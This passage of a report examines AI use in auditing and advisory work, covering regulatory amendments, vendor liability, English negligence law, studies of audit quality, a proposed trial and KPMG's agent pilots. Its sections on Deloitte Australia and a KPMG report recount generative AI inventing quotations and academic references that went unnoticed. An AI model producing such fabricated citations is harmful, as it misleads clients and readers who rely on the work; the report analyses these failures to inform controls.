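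One amendment narrows the firm's duty to check other audits for similar faults after finding one. The firm would have to check only if the original fault led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A tool that wrongly matched invoices could easily meet that condition, and its fault might affect hundreds of audits. A failure to record the tool's version might not meet it, but if many teams left the version out, the firm would struggle to identify which audits the faulty tool had affected.

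The PCAOB would also let firms take other safeguards into account when deciding whether their quality system has a deficiency. If certification missed a fault, for example, the firm could cite human review. That is reasonable if the firm knows its reviewers catch such errors, but very few firms can have measured this. The amendments also remove the requirement for an External QC Function, under which the largest firms would have needed an outsider to assess their judgements about their own quality systems.

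Finally, firms would keep documents about their quality systems for five years instead of seven, but the PCAOB requires them to keep audit files for seven. If a firm treated a tool's test results only as quality-system documents, it might destroy them while audit files still referred to them. The simplest solution is to keep the results for as long as the audit files.

### What the vendor answers for

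The vendor has no direct responsibility for the audit opinion, so its obligations to the firm come mainly from their contract. In *AI*, a commentary from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Jones and Highley (2026) write that liability is unlikely to shift to vendors, although no court has tested this. They expect vendors to use standard terms that exclude much of their liability, as IT consultants did.

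A contract for an AI audit tool might cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees, say £200,000. If a fault in the tool contributed to a £20 million claim against the audit firm, the firm could then recover at most 1% of it from the vendor. A large firm may be able to negotiate better terms than a small one. It could also ask for notice of updates, continued access to old versions and records of each run, which would help it defend its work.

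Responsibility is less clear in practice than the contract may suggest. Alys Jones writes in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the accountancy body ICAEW says firms need more clarity about where the developer's responsibilities end and the user's begin. ICAEW also thinks independent assurance over AI products may be hard to get while the market is so new. A firm could therefore remain fully responsible for a tool that neither it nor an independent reviewer has properly inspected.

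### Negligence, with and without AI

Regulators can fine an auditor for breaking professional standards, but a company that lost money because of a bad audit has to sue to recover it. Under English law, the company would usually claim that the auditor failed to use reasonable skill and care and so caused the loss. It is harder for individual investors to claim, because auditors do not ordinarily owe them a duty of care.

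In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on how these rules apply to AI. It covers harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them (*FutureProof*, 2026). The statement's main conclusion is that existing law can deal with most of these disputes. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable itself.

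A professional could be negligent by using AI without investigating it properly, testing it enough for the task or understanding its limits. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. Jones and Highley add that an error by the tool is unlikely to be a defence in itself. They expect FRC investigators to ask for records of why the firm chose the tool, how it tested the tool, how much the team used it, how the team reviewed the output and why it thought the results reliable enough. The FRC's documentation guidance covers most of these records, so a firm that follows it will already have much of its defence.

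Professionals could also be negligent for not using AI. Vos raised this possibility in 2024, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*, giving the example of an auditor who fails to use an AI tool to check a company's books for fraud. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the taskforce's narrower example, in which a business has too many similar transactions for people to practically review each one and an auditor fails to use AI to help detect anomalies and fraud.

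A court would ask whether a reasonable auditor of similar rank and specialism should have used AI in that situation. The answer would depend on professional guidance and expert evidence about what competent auditors do. Auditing standards still allow sampling, so a claimant would probably struggle today against an auditor who sampled properly. The argument that the auditor should have used AI will get stronger as more firms adopt these tools. It would be even stronger if the auditor's own firm required the tool. The FRC's journal-entry example involves an imaginary firm with such a requirement, which applies where the data is good enough and some fraud risk remains.

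The claimant would then have to show that using AI would probably have prevented the loss. This would be difficult if tests showed that the available tool caught only 40% of frauds of that kind. The taskforce recognises that causation can be hard to prove with opaque systems and suggests that experts could rerun prompts and try different scenarios. They would need the original inputs and, ideally, the original model. A firm that kept neither might find it harder to show that its tool was not to blame.

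The taskforce sees no reason courts could not relax the usual test when proof is impossible, as they have done before. In *Fairchild*, a case about workers with an asbestos-related cancer, scientists could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Whether a court would extend this to a missed fraud is very uncertain.

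### Deloitte Australia's report

The best-documented failure of AI controls at a large accounting firm so far occurred in advisory work, not an audit. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review whether the IT system behind a set of welfare compliance rules was working as intended. The resulting report's title included the words "Independent Assurance Review", but the report gave no opinion on financial statements.

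The department published the report in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), it included a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, drew attention to the errors.

Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show how several controls failed. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to complete and format citations and summarise a legal case. The firm acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors and that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about AI. The original report's methodology did not mention even the agreed use of AI, and Deloitte added that disclosure in the corrected version.

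Whatever review the report received before delivery did not catch the invented references, and the department accepted and published the report without noticing them. Deloitte conducted a thorough review under its chief risk officer only after a journalist contacted the department.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, and CFO Dive reported that the department had confirmed a refund of over A$97,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a conclusion can be right even when some of its references are false. But a reader of the original report could not have checked the reasoning that relied on the false references, and an audit file with the same fault would fail the experienced-auditor test on those points.

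### Enforcement so far

No enforcement case centred on an auditor's use of AI seems to have made the news by early December 2026, though a disciplinary order could mention AI without attracting coverage. The PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026) records the creation of five specialised enforcement units in November, but the headlines from August to November mention no AI case.

This is weak evidence that firms are using AI well. The FRC found no generative AI in the risk assessment or evidence tools of the six largest UK firms in 2024, so few audits could have led to a case. If a faulty tool damaged an audit of 2025 accounts and the case took as long as PwC's, the fine would come in 2031 or 2032.

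## Audit quality: whether AI's effect can be measured

Audit quality is how well an audit meets auditing standards and detects material misstatement. Outsiders can rarely observe it directly. Most companies' accounts contain no material misstatement, so a careless audit produces the same clean opinion as a careful one. When an auditor finds a misstatement, the client usually corrects it before publication, so the public never hears of it. If the auditor misses one, it may stay hidden for years or permanently.

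Suppose two firms each audit 1,000 companies, and 50 of each firm's clients have a material misstatement in their draft accounts. One firm misses 20% of these misstatements and the other misses 10%, so they give ten and five wrong opinions. If half of the missed misstatements become public, the worse firm will have about five known failures and the better one two or three. Chance can easily hide a gap that small. Nearly one time in four, the better firm would have as many known failures as the worse firm, or more.

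An audit firm has more information than outsiders do, but none of the six UK firms in the FRC's review formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers and regulators rely on indirect measures instead:

| Measure | Why it may reflect audit quality | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements (corrections to published accounts) | The auditor approved accounts that were wrong | Misstatements that nobody discovers |
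| Inspection findings | A regulator judged that the audit fell short of the standards | Whether the accounts were wrong, and any audit the regulator did not inspect |
| Accuracy of going-concern opinions (warnings that a company may fail) | Later events show whether the company survived | Most other parts of the audit |
| Audit fees and hours | More work may mean a more thorough audit | Whether less work means efficiency or neglect |
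| Time to close the monthly books | Faster accounts may mean smoother processes | Whether the accounts are right, and the audit itself |

Some of these measures can get worse as audits improve. If a new tool finds an error in last year's published accounts, the client has to restate them, so restatements may rise. Restatements may also fall for reasons unrelated to the auditor. For example, a client that uses AI to keep more accurate books will have fewer errors for the auditor to miss.

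### AI hiring before language models

The best-known study of AI and audit quality, by Fedyk and colleagues (2022), covers 36 large American audit firms from 2010 to 2019, before auditors had chatbots. The researchers had no direct record of how much AI each firm used, so they searched the CVs of more than 310,000 employees for terms such as "machine learning" to count AI specialists. Specialists made up 0.08% of staff in 2010 and 0.37% in 2019.

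The researchers then tested whether a firm's clients restated their accounts less often after the firm hired more AI specialists over the previous three years. They controlled for the year and for the clients' size, growth, profitability and industry. An increase of one standard deviation in the specialists' share of staff was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement and a 1.4% lower likelihood of a material one.

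These figures should be percentage points, because the researchers used a linear model of a yes-or-no outcome. That would be a very large effect, since about 14% of clients restated their accounts and a drop of five points would remove more than a third of restatements. Yet one standard deviation was only 0.07% of staff, or 35 people at a firm of 50,000.

Thirty-five specialists could conceivably do that much if they built tools that every audit team used. The results fit this idea, since hiring across the whole firm mattered much more than hiring in the local office. But the size of the effect suggests that AI hiring was partly a sign of something else, such as better management or more spending on training.

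Fedyk and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. The result barely changed when they allowed for firms' hiring of software engineers and data analysts, and the clients' own AI hiring made almost no difference. The effect was larger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, as expected if the tools were spreading. But the researchers had no measure of management quality or training budgets. Their statistical tests allowed for repeated observations of the same client, but not for what clients of the same audit firm had in common. With only 36 firms, the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

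In the same study, audit fees were 2.1% lower three years after a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring, and the number of junior accounting staff was 11.8% lower after four years. The restatements suggest that audits improved, even though lower fees and staffing would indicate a decline in quality if they were treated as signs of effort.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used the same method of identifying AI specialists at 648 offices of 163 American firms between 2011 and 2019. They compared how audit quality changed at offices that hired an AI specialist and at offices that had none. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between offices, such as a stronger local culture. Offices with AI staff gave more accurate opinions on whether clients would survive and whether clients' internal controls worked. Their clients were also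 less likely to have material restatements or restatements involving an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Both studies found that audit quality rose, but many of their other findings differ. Law and Shen found 4.3% more auditor jobs at offices with AI staff and no evidence of lower costs or fees. When they reran the earlier study's analysis of jobs, the result seemed to depend on how they controlled for firm size. They also found better audits at the local offices that hired AI staff, where Fedyk and colleagues had found little effect.

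An office might also hire its first AI specialist just as it gets a better leader or wins easier clients. To deal with this, Law and Shen repeated their analysis using the local supply of AI specialists, which affects how easily an office can hire them. They argue that this supply has no direct connection with the number of auditor jobs, and their results held. The argument seems weaker for audit quality, because a city with many AI specialists probably also has more technically skilled auditors and clients.

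Both datasets end in 2019, when auditors mostly used AI to spot unusual transactions, predict figures and extract text from documents. Those tools could miss a problem, but they didn't write fluent memos citing contract clauses that don't exist, as language models can. The studies are reasonable evidence that firms investing in AI in the 2010s also did better audits, but weak evidence about the effect of language models.

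### Generative AI in bookkeeping

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) covers generative AI, but its evidence comes from accountants who keep companies' books rather than from auditors. Choi and Xie worked with a vendor of AI accounting software, surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine tasks to more demanding work.

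The first figure may mean that the accountants worked on each existing client more often instead of taking on new ones. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall.

Accountants who used AI also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) puts the average close at 21.6 days, so the saving is about 35%. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* adds that AI users' ledgers were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of accounts used to classify transactions. Neither figure shows that the books were more accurate. For example, a bookkeeper can split "travel" into flights, hotels and taxis and still record a private trip as a business one.

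The comparison between users and non-users has the same weakness as the hiring studies. Accountants who adopt AI early may already have been better organised, and companies that buy AI software may keep tidier records.

Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior accountants were more likely than senior ones to accept the AI's output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, and that they gained less from using it. Senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped. If audit juniors behave the same way, a tool that refers doubtful cases to a person will be much less safe when that person is a junior. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions.

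### The American inspection results of 2026

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest American audit firms. The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means that, in the inspectors' view, the firm did not have sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) gives the rates for the Big 4 together and for EY:

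| Year of inspection | Big 4 | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The post's author calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times for the Big 4 and once in 6,000 times for EY. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each firm, so EY went from roughly 18 deficient audits to three. KPMG had the highest deficiency rate of the four in 2025, at 13%, which was lower than any of the four firms' rates in 2024.

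In September, Cohn (2026) wrote in *EY reports improved audit quality* that EY's own report on its American audits showed the firm's biggest improvement ever in PCAOB findings. EY was describing the same inspections, so its report is not a second measurement.

AI may have helped a little, and the firms were investing heavily in it, but it can hardly have more than halved the deficiency rate in one year. Inspections in 2025 would mostly have examined audits of 2024 accounts. In IFIAR's *Use of technology in audits* (2025), published that March, the regulators said that most of their inspections had so far found minimal use of AI in public company audits. The FRC's review of British firms in 2024 had similar findings.

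Ordinary investment in training, supervision and fixing past faults could explain more, because the rate was already falling. The post's author extended the earlier trend to estimate a rate of 14–17% for 2025, depending on the starting year. By that estimate, continued improvement would account for between a quarter and a half of the 12-point drop.

The remaining explanation is that the regulator changed. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. The author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the inspectors had proposed, and offers two pieces of circumstantial evidence. A year earlier the PCAOB had published a staff study of the firms' improvement, but this time the improvement was much larger and the PCAOB didn't explain it. The final reports on the Big 4 are also dated from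 21 May to 22 July, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Some firms may have spent that time disputing their draft findings.

The author admits that this is speculation, because American law keeps the inspection process confidential. The new chair took office in February 2026, when most of the 2025 fieldwork was presumably over, so the new leadership had more opportunity to soften the reports than to soften the inspections. Even if firms got findings removed, those findings may have been wrong.

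A client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, can easily learn more by asking the firm how its draft inspection report differed from the final one. The firm is allowed to answer. If the drafts contained many more deficiencies, much of the improvement happened after the inspectors had finished. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the inspection results are very weak evidence of AI's effect on audit quality.

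### Inspections in other countries

IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) shows that the share of listed-company and similar audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025 across the Big 4, BDO and Grant Thornton. These six worldwide networks supply many of their tools centrally, so if the tools had greatly improved audits, the improvement should have appeared outside the United States too.

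This is only a rough comparison. The survey mostly covers reports that regulators issued in the year to June 2025, so it does not include the latest American results. Regulators also differ in how they inspect, and some have recently tightened their inspections of firms' quality systems. IFIAR warns that the survey does not measure changes in audit quality and that a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Only 35 of the 52 participating regulators track whether a finding leads to a material misstatement.

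Auditors' use of technology can also lead to inspection findings. In IFIAR's 2024 survey, 31% of regulators reported cases in which auditors had not used an automated tool as intended, up from 29% a year earlier. The most common faults included misinterpreting a tool's results and testing too few of the unusual items it had flagged. Most of these tools were probably older analytics, but auditors could easily make both mistakes with a language model.

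IFIAR's 2026 report on technology does not estimate AI's effect either. The South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026) says the report describes how technology can improve quality, for example through more consistent work and better risk assessment, and warns about relying too much on outputs. In 2025 the regulators asked firms to prioritize the tools that would most improve audit quality. IFIAR's *監査におけるテクノロジーの活用* (2026), a Japanese translation of the report's executive summary, adds that these tools should meet defined, measurable objectives, and gives as an example tools that can demonstrate consistent improvement. This is a sensible change, because a firm that launches a tool without deciding what it should improve can later pick whichever measure happened to rise.

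### A trial that could settle the question

Planting misstatements solves the main problem with all these measures, because the researchers know which misstatements the auditors should find. A firm could copy about 95 finished audits, limit the work to one area such as revenue, and plant four material misstatements in each copy. Two teams would audit each copy separately, one of them chosen at random to use AI tools. The people marking the results would not know which teams had the tools. Other copies without planted misstatements would show how many false alarms each method raises.

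Random assignment matters most here because it prevents the better auditors from choosing the tools. It is practical, at least in accounting work. Sex, Drugs and Economics describes a pilot experiment in which Choi and Xie gave AI help to randomly chosen participants.

The number 95 comes from a standard formula. If the two methods miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the misstatements, the number of misstatements needed for each method is roughly:

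*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If teams without AI miss 20% of misstatements and teams with it miss 10%, *n* is about 200. But a good team will tend to find all four misstatements in its copy and a poor one will tend to miss several, so four results from one team give less information than four from different teams. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same team, the trial needs 1.9 times as many misstatements, or about 370 for each method. About 95 audits with four misstatements each would be enough. At 40 hours for each of the 190 teams, the work would take 7,600 hours, plus the time spent on the clean copies. A large firm could manage this.

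Relying on real failures would take far longer. In the example of the two firms with 1,000 clients each, the same difference in miss rates produced known failures in 0.5% and 0.25% of audits. The formula then gives a sample of about 9,400 audits for each method, and the failures would take several more years to surface.

A firm could instead introduce a tool at randomly chosen offices and compare their inspection results with those of other offices. This would test the tool on real clients, but too few audits are inspected. Detecting a halving of the current Big 4 deficiency rate, from 8% to 4%, would require about 550 inspected audits in each group. The PCAOB inspects about 256 Big 4 audits a year, so collecting enough would take more than four years even if all four firms took part. By then the firms would have replaced the tool many times. A firm could get results sooner by also using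 its internal inspections, if the inspectors didn't know which offices had the tool.

Even the trial with planted misstatements would probably miss a rare total failure, such as a tool that can't read an unusual ledger format. If this affects one client in 200, a trial with 95 clients has about a 62% chance (0.995⁹⁵) of including no affected clients. By the rule of three, a firm would need about 600 clients without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200.

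The trial would also leave out the client. A team working on a copy of an old file can't question the finance director or write to a customer, which is how auditors uncover some frauds. Researchers could have people play those parts, as firms do in training exercises, but that would cost more. The result would also apply only to the kinds of misstatement the researchers planted.

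## Scope of deployment: how the controls decide what AI may do

Until someone runs a trial like that, firms have to decide how widely to use AI without knowing how it affects audit quality. The scope of a tool's use has four dimensions: which tasks it performs, which clients the firm uses it for, how much freedom it has to choose its own steps, and how much the audit team relies on its output. Reliance, which is the hardest for outsiders to see, is the extent to which the team does less of other work because it has the tool's output.

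A firm can set each dimension separately. Suppose a lease tool only extracts end dates, always in the same steps, but the team uses the dates without checking them against the leases. A research agent at the same firm searches the web for news about any client, with no fixed steps, but the team uses the results only as ideas for what to look into. An error by the lease tool could do more harm, even though the research agent has a broader task and more freedom.

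### The firm's levers

The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes most of the ways a firm can limit a tool. Each makes the tool more reliable, or its errors less harmful, but also makes it less useful:

| Lever | What the firm gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use cases | Deeper testing and simpler training | Uses that nobody foresaw |
| Criteria for clients and data | The tool works on material like its test cases | Teams with unusual clients do the work by hand |
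| Prompt library | Specialists write the prompts and the firm tests them | Questions that fit one client only |
| Fixed settings | Every team runs a configuration that the firm has tested | Extra reasoning time for a difficult document |
| Fixed workflow | The firm knows every step in advance | The ability to change course |
| Limits on actions | Fewer mistakes reach people outside the team | Some of the time saved, because people complete the step |
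| Required review | A chance to catch errors before they matter | More of the time saved |

KPMG lists a "certified prompt library" among the features of its audit technology. In the FRC's board-minutes example, an auditor who wants to change a prewritten prompt asks a central technical team whether the change is appropriate. This allows some flexibility, but the auditor has to wait for an answer and the firm probably won't have tested the new wording.

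Much of the gain in reliability from restricting a tool's settings comes from concentrating the tests on fewer configurations. Suppose a firm runs 1,200 test cases and the tool passes all of them. If the tool has one prompt and fixed settings, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 0.25%. If auditors can choose between two reasoning modes and turn web search on or off, there are four configurations with 300 tests each, and the limit for each is 1%. With six prompts as well, there are 24 configurations with 50 tests each, and the limit rises to about 6%. The firm could pool the results if it had evidence that the configurations behave alike.

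Tighter control does not always make a tool more reliable. The FRC warns that a fixed, linear workflow can be too brittle because the tool can't revisit an earlier step when it meets something unexpected. For example, a tool might record a lease's end date, then find an amendment letter that changes the date. The designers could add a rule that sends the tool back to the lease whenever it finds an amendment. This would solve the problem without letting the tool choose its own steps, but such rules only cover situations the designers anticipated.

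Limits on what an AI tool may do mostly reduce the harm from its errors, not how often they happen. The FRC suggests rules on what actions a tool may take, when it may repeat a step, which other software it may use and when it needs human authorisation. If the tool gives a contract the wrong risk score, the team can run it again. But the team can't take back an email to a client's customer, and a badly worded one might warn a dishonest employee that the auditors doubt a particular invoice. If the tool drafts 60 emails to customers and an auditor spends an hour reading and sending them, the firm avoids much of that risk with little extra work.

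### When to tighten the rules

The FRC lists eight factors that may lead a firm to be more prescriptive about when or how auditors use a tool:

- The firm built the tool for one specific use.
- Deficient output would pose a significant risk to audit quality.
- Auditors' own prompts produce materially worse output than those of professional prompt engineers.
- The firm has tested only a few prompts, settings and uses.
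- Tests show that performance is sensitive to changes in the prompt, settings or use.
- In a pilot, teams did not consistently use the tool properly or in the right situations.
- Reviewers may not reliably notice deficient output.
- Review is effective only if it includes certain activities or the reviewer has certain skills.

The FRC leaves the weighing of these factors to professional judgement. A firm can measure some of them quite easily, for instance by giving the same 300 tasks to ordinary auditors and to prompt specialists. If the auditors' prompts failed on 12% of the tasks and the specialists' on 4%, a compulsory prompt library would make sense. If the figures were 5% and 4%, letting auditors write their own prompts would probably be worth the extra errors.

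The risk that reviewers will miss deficient output is much harder to rule out, because hardly any firm seems to have measured how many of a language model's errors its reviewers catch. Until a firm has measured this, it should probably assume that this risk applies to any tool whose output matters and whose errors aren't obvious.

### From controls to scope

A firm's controls also largely determine which limits it should loosen first. A team should rely on an output only as far as earlier tests of the tool, or checks of the output itself, give it grounds for confidence. Test results apply only to similar cases, and a full check can take as much work as doing the task by hand. Reliance should therefore grow first in narrow tasks on which the firm can test the tool well and in tasks whose output is easy to check.

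Here is a rough ranking of some tasks on that basis:

| Task | Do test results carry over? | Is a full check cheap? | Reasonable reliance today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing figures to the ledger | Mostly | Yes, software can recompute them | High |
| Matching invoices to delivery notes | Yes, for familiar formats | No, but samples are | High for what the documents show |
| Selecting risky contracts | Yes, for the types tested | No | Moderate, alongside other work on revenue |
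| Summarising board minutes | Partly | No | Low, so the auditor still reads them |
| Estimating bad debts | Poorly if the economy changes | No | Low, as one view among several |

The argument supports putting the tasks in order, but how much a firm should rely on AI for each one also depends on what is at stake and what other evidence the audit team has. A firm could reasonably use a barely tested tool on an account too small to contain a material misstatement, or give a well-tested tool only a minor role in auditing a bank's loan losses.

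### Work that no human team could do

The FRC allows a higher risk of deficient output from an AI tool if the expected audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. This partly supports the argument for using AI on work that no audit team would do by hand, such as reading 8,000 contracts or examining a million ledger entries one by one, even if checking the output would take as much effort as the work itself.

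The objection is right about using such a tool alongside the usual procedure, but not about relying on it. Suppose the usual procedure misses 20% of misstatements and a new tool misses 70%. If the team runs both and their misses are independent, only 14% of misstatements get past both. The firm therefore needs very little confidence in the tool to justify adding it, as long as false alarms don't take up too much time.

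If the team cuts back the usual procedure because it has the tool, and the reduced procedure misses 35%, the two together miss 24.5%, which is worse than the old procedure alone. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 29% for the reduced procedure. To know how far it can cut, the firm must test to get a good estimate of the tool's miss rate and of how far its misses overlap with the auditors'.

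Adding a tool without relying on it is hard in practice, because a clean result from the tool may lead the team to check its own sample less carefully.

### Would more capable models change the order?

Firms judge newly qualified accountants by their exam results and past work, and assume that someone who has done well at many tasks will manage a similar new one. They don't test them on 300 leases before allowing them to read one. If a model is good at nearly everything, firms could arguably treat it the same way.

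This seriously challenges the premise that test results carry over only to similar cases. But firms have long experience of which abilities go together in people. Models' abilities are less predictable from one task to the next, as Panda's experiment showed when two later Claude models did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4. A model's misunderstanding could also affect every audit that uses it, whereas a new accountant's usually affects a few.

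But firms could measure how well a tool's abilities carry over to new uses. A large firm could record how the tool performed on each new use before anyone adjusted it. If the firm had tried 60 new uses, chosen regardless of how easy they looked, and found no serious problems, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than about 5% of such uses would have one. The firm could then approve the next low-risk use after much less testing. The premise that abilities don't reliably carry over may well weaken as models improve and firms build up such records.

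Tight rules also exclude more useful work as models improve. A firm that limits staff to a library of 40 prompts gives up little if the model can do only 50 useful things, but a great deal if it can do 5,000. Firms will therefore feel more pressure to widen a tool's scope, whether or not they have the test results to support it.

### Project Exponential

In 2026 KPMG's UK firm had AI agents audit a real company while the firm's auditors carried out the normal audit. The client was an unnamed member of the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London stock market. Most public details come from a Financial Times interview with Cath Burnet, the firm's head of audit.

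Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* that AI had previously helped with separate tasks, but no firm had used it throughout a large British audit. In KPMG's trial, Project Exponential, agents worked in every phase. They gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. KPMG built the system in four months with a team of two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants, who also operated it.

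Accounts differ on the number of agents. Umesh reports more than 100, as does Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, reports 100, while Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, reports "dozens". The first three draw on the Financial Times, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The number matters little because designers can split the same work among ten agents or a hundred.

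According to Kobie, staff still told the agents what to do, supplied data from previous audits when necessary, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. They also challenged the agents' conclusions, according to Daily Pioneer. When one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, an auditor stepped in. Burnet said the team had a "different shape and size" from a normal one, but the reports don't give its size or hours. The trial therefore provides no public evidence on whether agents make an audit cheaper. KPMG saw opportunities to save time but declined to say whether clients would pay lower fees.

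Burnet told reporters that the agents' audit matched the normal one "in most cases", and that the agents went deeper in several areas and sometimes asked better questions. This is encouraging for a system built in four months. But KPMG has apparently not published how many results matched, how serious the differences were or which side was right, and the people who judged the questions worked for the firm that built the system.

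Agreement with the normal team is also weaker evidence than it seems. The agents had information from previous audits, which may have led them to the same conclusions as the auditors, right or wrong. If the company's accounts contained no material misstatement, even a careless audit would have reached the right answer. If managers had hidden something well, both audits could have missed it.

KPMG's Project Exponential trial covered almost every audit task, but for only one client. The agents had some freedom under close supervision, and KPMG did not rely on their work for its audit opinion. The trial is therefore consistent with the case for expanding reliance slowly. A firm can let agents try an entire audit at little risk to shareholders if people also do the whole audit.

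KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before considering wider use. Burnet said the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits and that few companies had clean enough data. Even if all 20 audits went well, making 21 successes in a row, KPMG could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on similar clients was below about 13%. If KPMG chose the 20 partly for their clean data, the result would not carry over to clients with messy records, who Burnet's remark suggests are the majority.

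The system logs every interaction with a timestamp, down to single characters, which would help a firm find where a run went wrong. But with more than 100 agents, the log could be far too long to read in full, so a reviewer would still need a summary or a way to find the important steps.

Burnet doesn't think AI will ever run an audit, because reaching a conclusion requires human judgement. Others expect software to monitor companies' finances continuously and make most auditors redundant. A single trial of a new system can't settle the question. People were needed in this trial partly because an agent failed at matching documents, and a later version may not have that weakness.

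### What the firms say about their programmes

KPMG's American firm has introduced AI agents in stages. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* reported that the firm would start piloting orchestration agents as early as that summer. These agents choose which other agents suit a task and start the next steps. The firm planned to use them to audit the values of physical assets, such as equipment and warehouses, and to test clients' revenue processes.

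Both areas include plenty of documents to match, which suits a cautious start, but neither consists only of matching. For example, an invoice shows what a company paid for a warehouse, but not whether the building is still worth that much. Revenue is also a common area for fraud, so the firm would need to choose carefully which revenue tests to give to AI.

Thomas Mackenzie, who leads audit technology at KPMG's American firm, described a simpler use of AI to Zaki, a journalist at CFO.com. An agent identifies the expenses to test, reads the supporting documents, extracts the dates and amounts, runs the tests and writes the working paper. A person then reviews the results. Mackenzie said KPMG pilots a new technology, then deploys it to a limited group before scaling up, which isn't the fastest approach but lets the firm control the rollout.

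In November, KPMG (2026) announced the American launch of a platform on which agents orchestrate workflows that auditors direct and review. Burnet's caution in the same week concerned agents that attempt a whole audit. KPMG's agents have a much narrower scope, since they carry out set parts of an audit under an auditor's direction.

EY announced a global roll-out of agentic AI in April 2026. It has built AI agents into its audit work, according to ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations*. According to Daily Pioneer, PwC's global assurance leader, Andy Hammond, told the Financial Times that the firm has also run AI through the full audit process alongside normal audits.

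The firms wrote these accounts of their own programmes, and they have a commercial interest in sounding advanced. They also say much more about tasks and clients than about how far auditors rely on the AI. A firm that builds agents into its audits might let teams skip procedures they used to perform, or it might have an agent draft working papers that auditors then check line by line. To find out which, an audit committee could ask the firm what work the team no longer does because of the tool.

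Mackenzie and Burnet both compare whole-population testing to stretching a filter or net across an entire river, and sampling to dipping into it. The comparison holds only for errors that are visible in the client's data, which would not include a side deal that nobody wrote down.

### Audit, tax and advisory work

The large accounting firms also prepare tax returns and advise companies and governments, often using the same underlying AI models. The case for limiting reliance on AI applies there too, but outsiders do less to enforce it. Audit regulators inspect audit files to check whether the evidence supported the opinion. A tax authority may challenge a return, but it mainly checks whether the tax is right, not how the firm reached the figure, and in most consulting work the client is the only outside check.

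A client can be a good check on a report, because it knows its own business and can question the report before using it. But clients often hire advisers because they lack the expertise to do the work themselves, and the Australian government published Deloitte's faulty report without noticing the invented references. In June 2026, *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) described an investigation that found flaws in many of the references in a KPMG report on agentic AI. Checking references takes little effort, so controls should work best on this kind of task. These failures suggest that even an easy check doesn't help much unless somebody is required to do it.

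A firm could reasonably allow AI more freedom in some advisory work than in audits. If an AI tool suggests ten ways to cut a client's delivery costs and two are useless, the client loses little. A wrong audit opinion can mislead thousands of investors who had no say in the choice of tool. However, staff who move between services may carry the looser habits into audits.

Using an audit tool's findings in advisory work raises a separate concern about auditor independence. In November 2026, the FRC published guidance on auditors who share AI-derived insights with the companies they audit. The regulator said this could threaten auditors' integrity, objectivity and independence, but it did not ban the use of AI (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). It also warned firms against overhyping AI to sell additional services to clients (Hodge, 2026,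 *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

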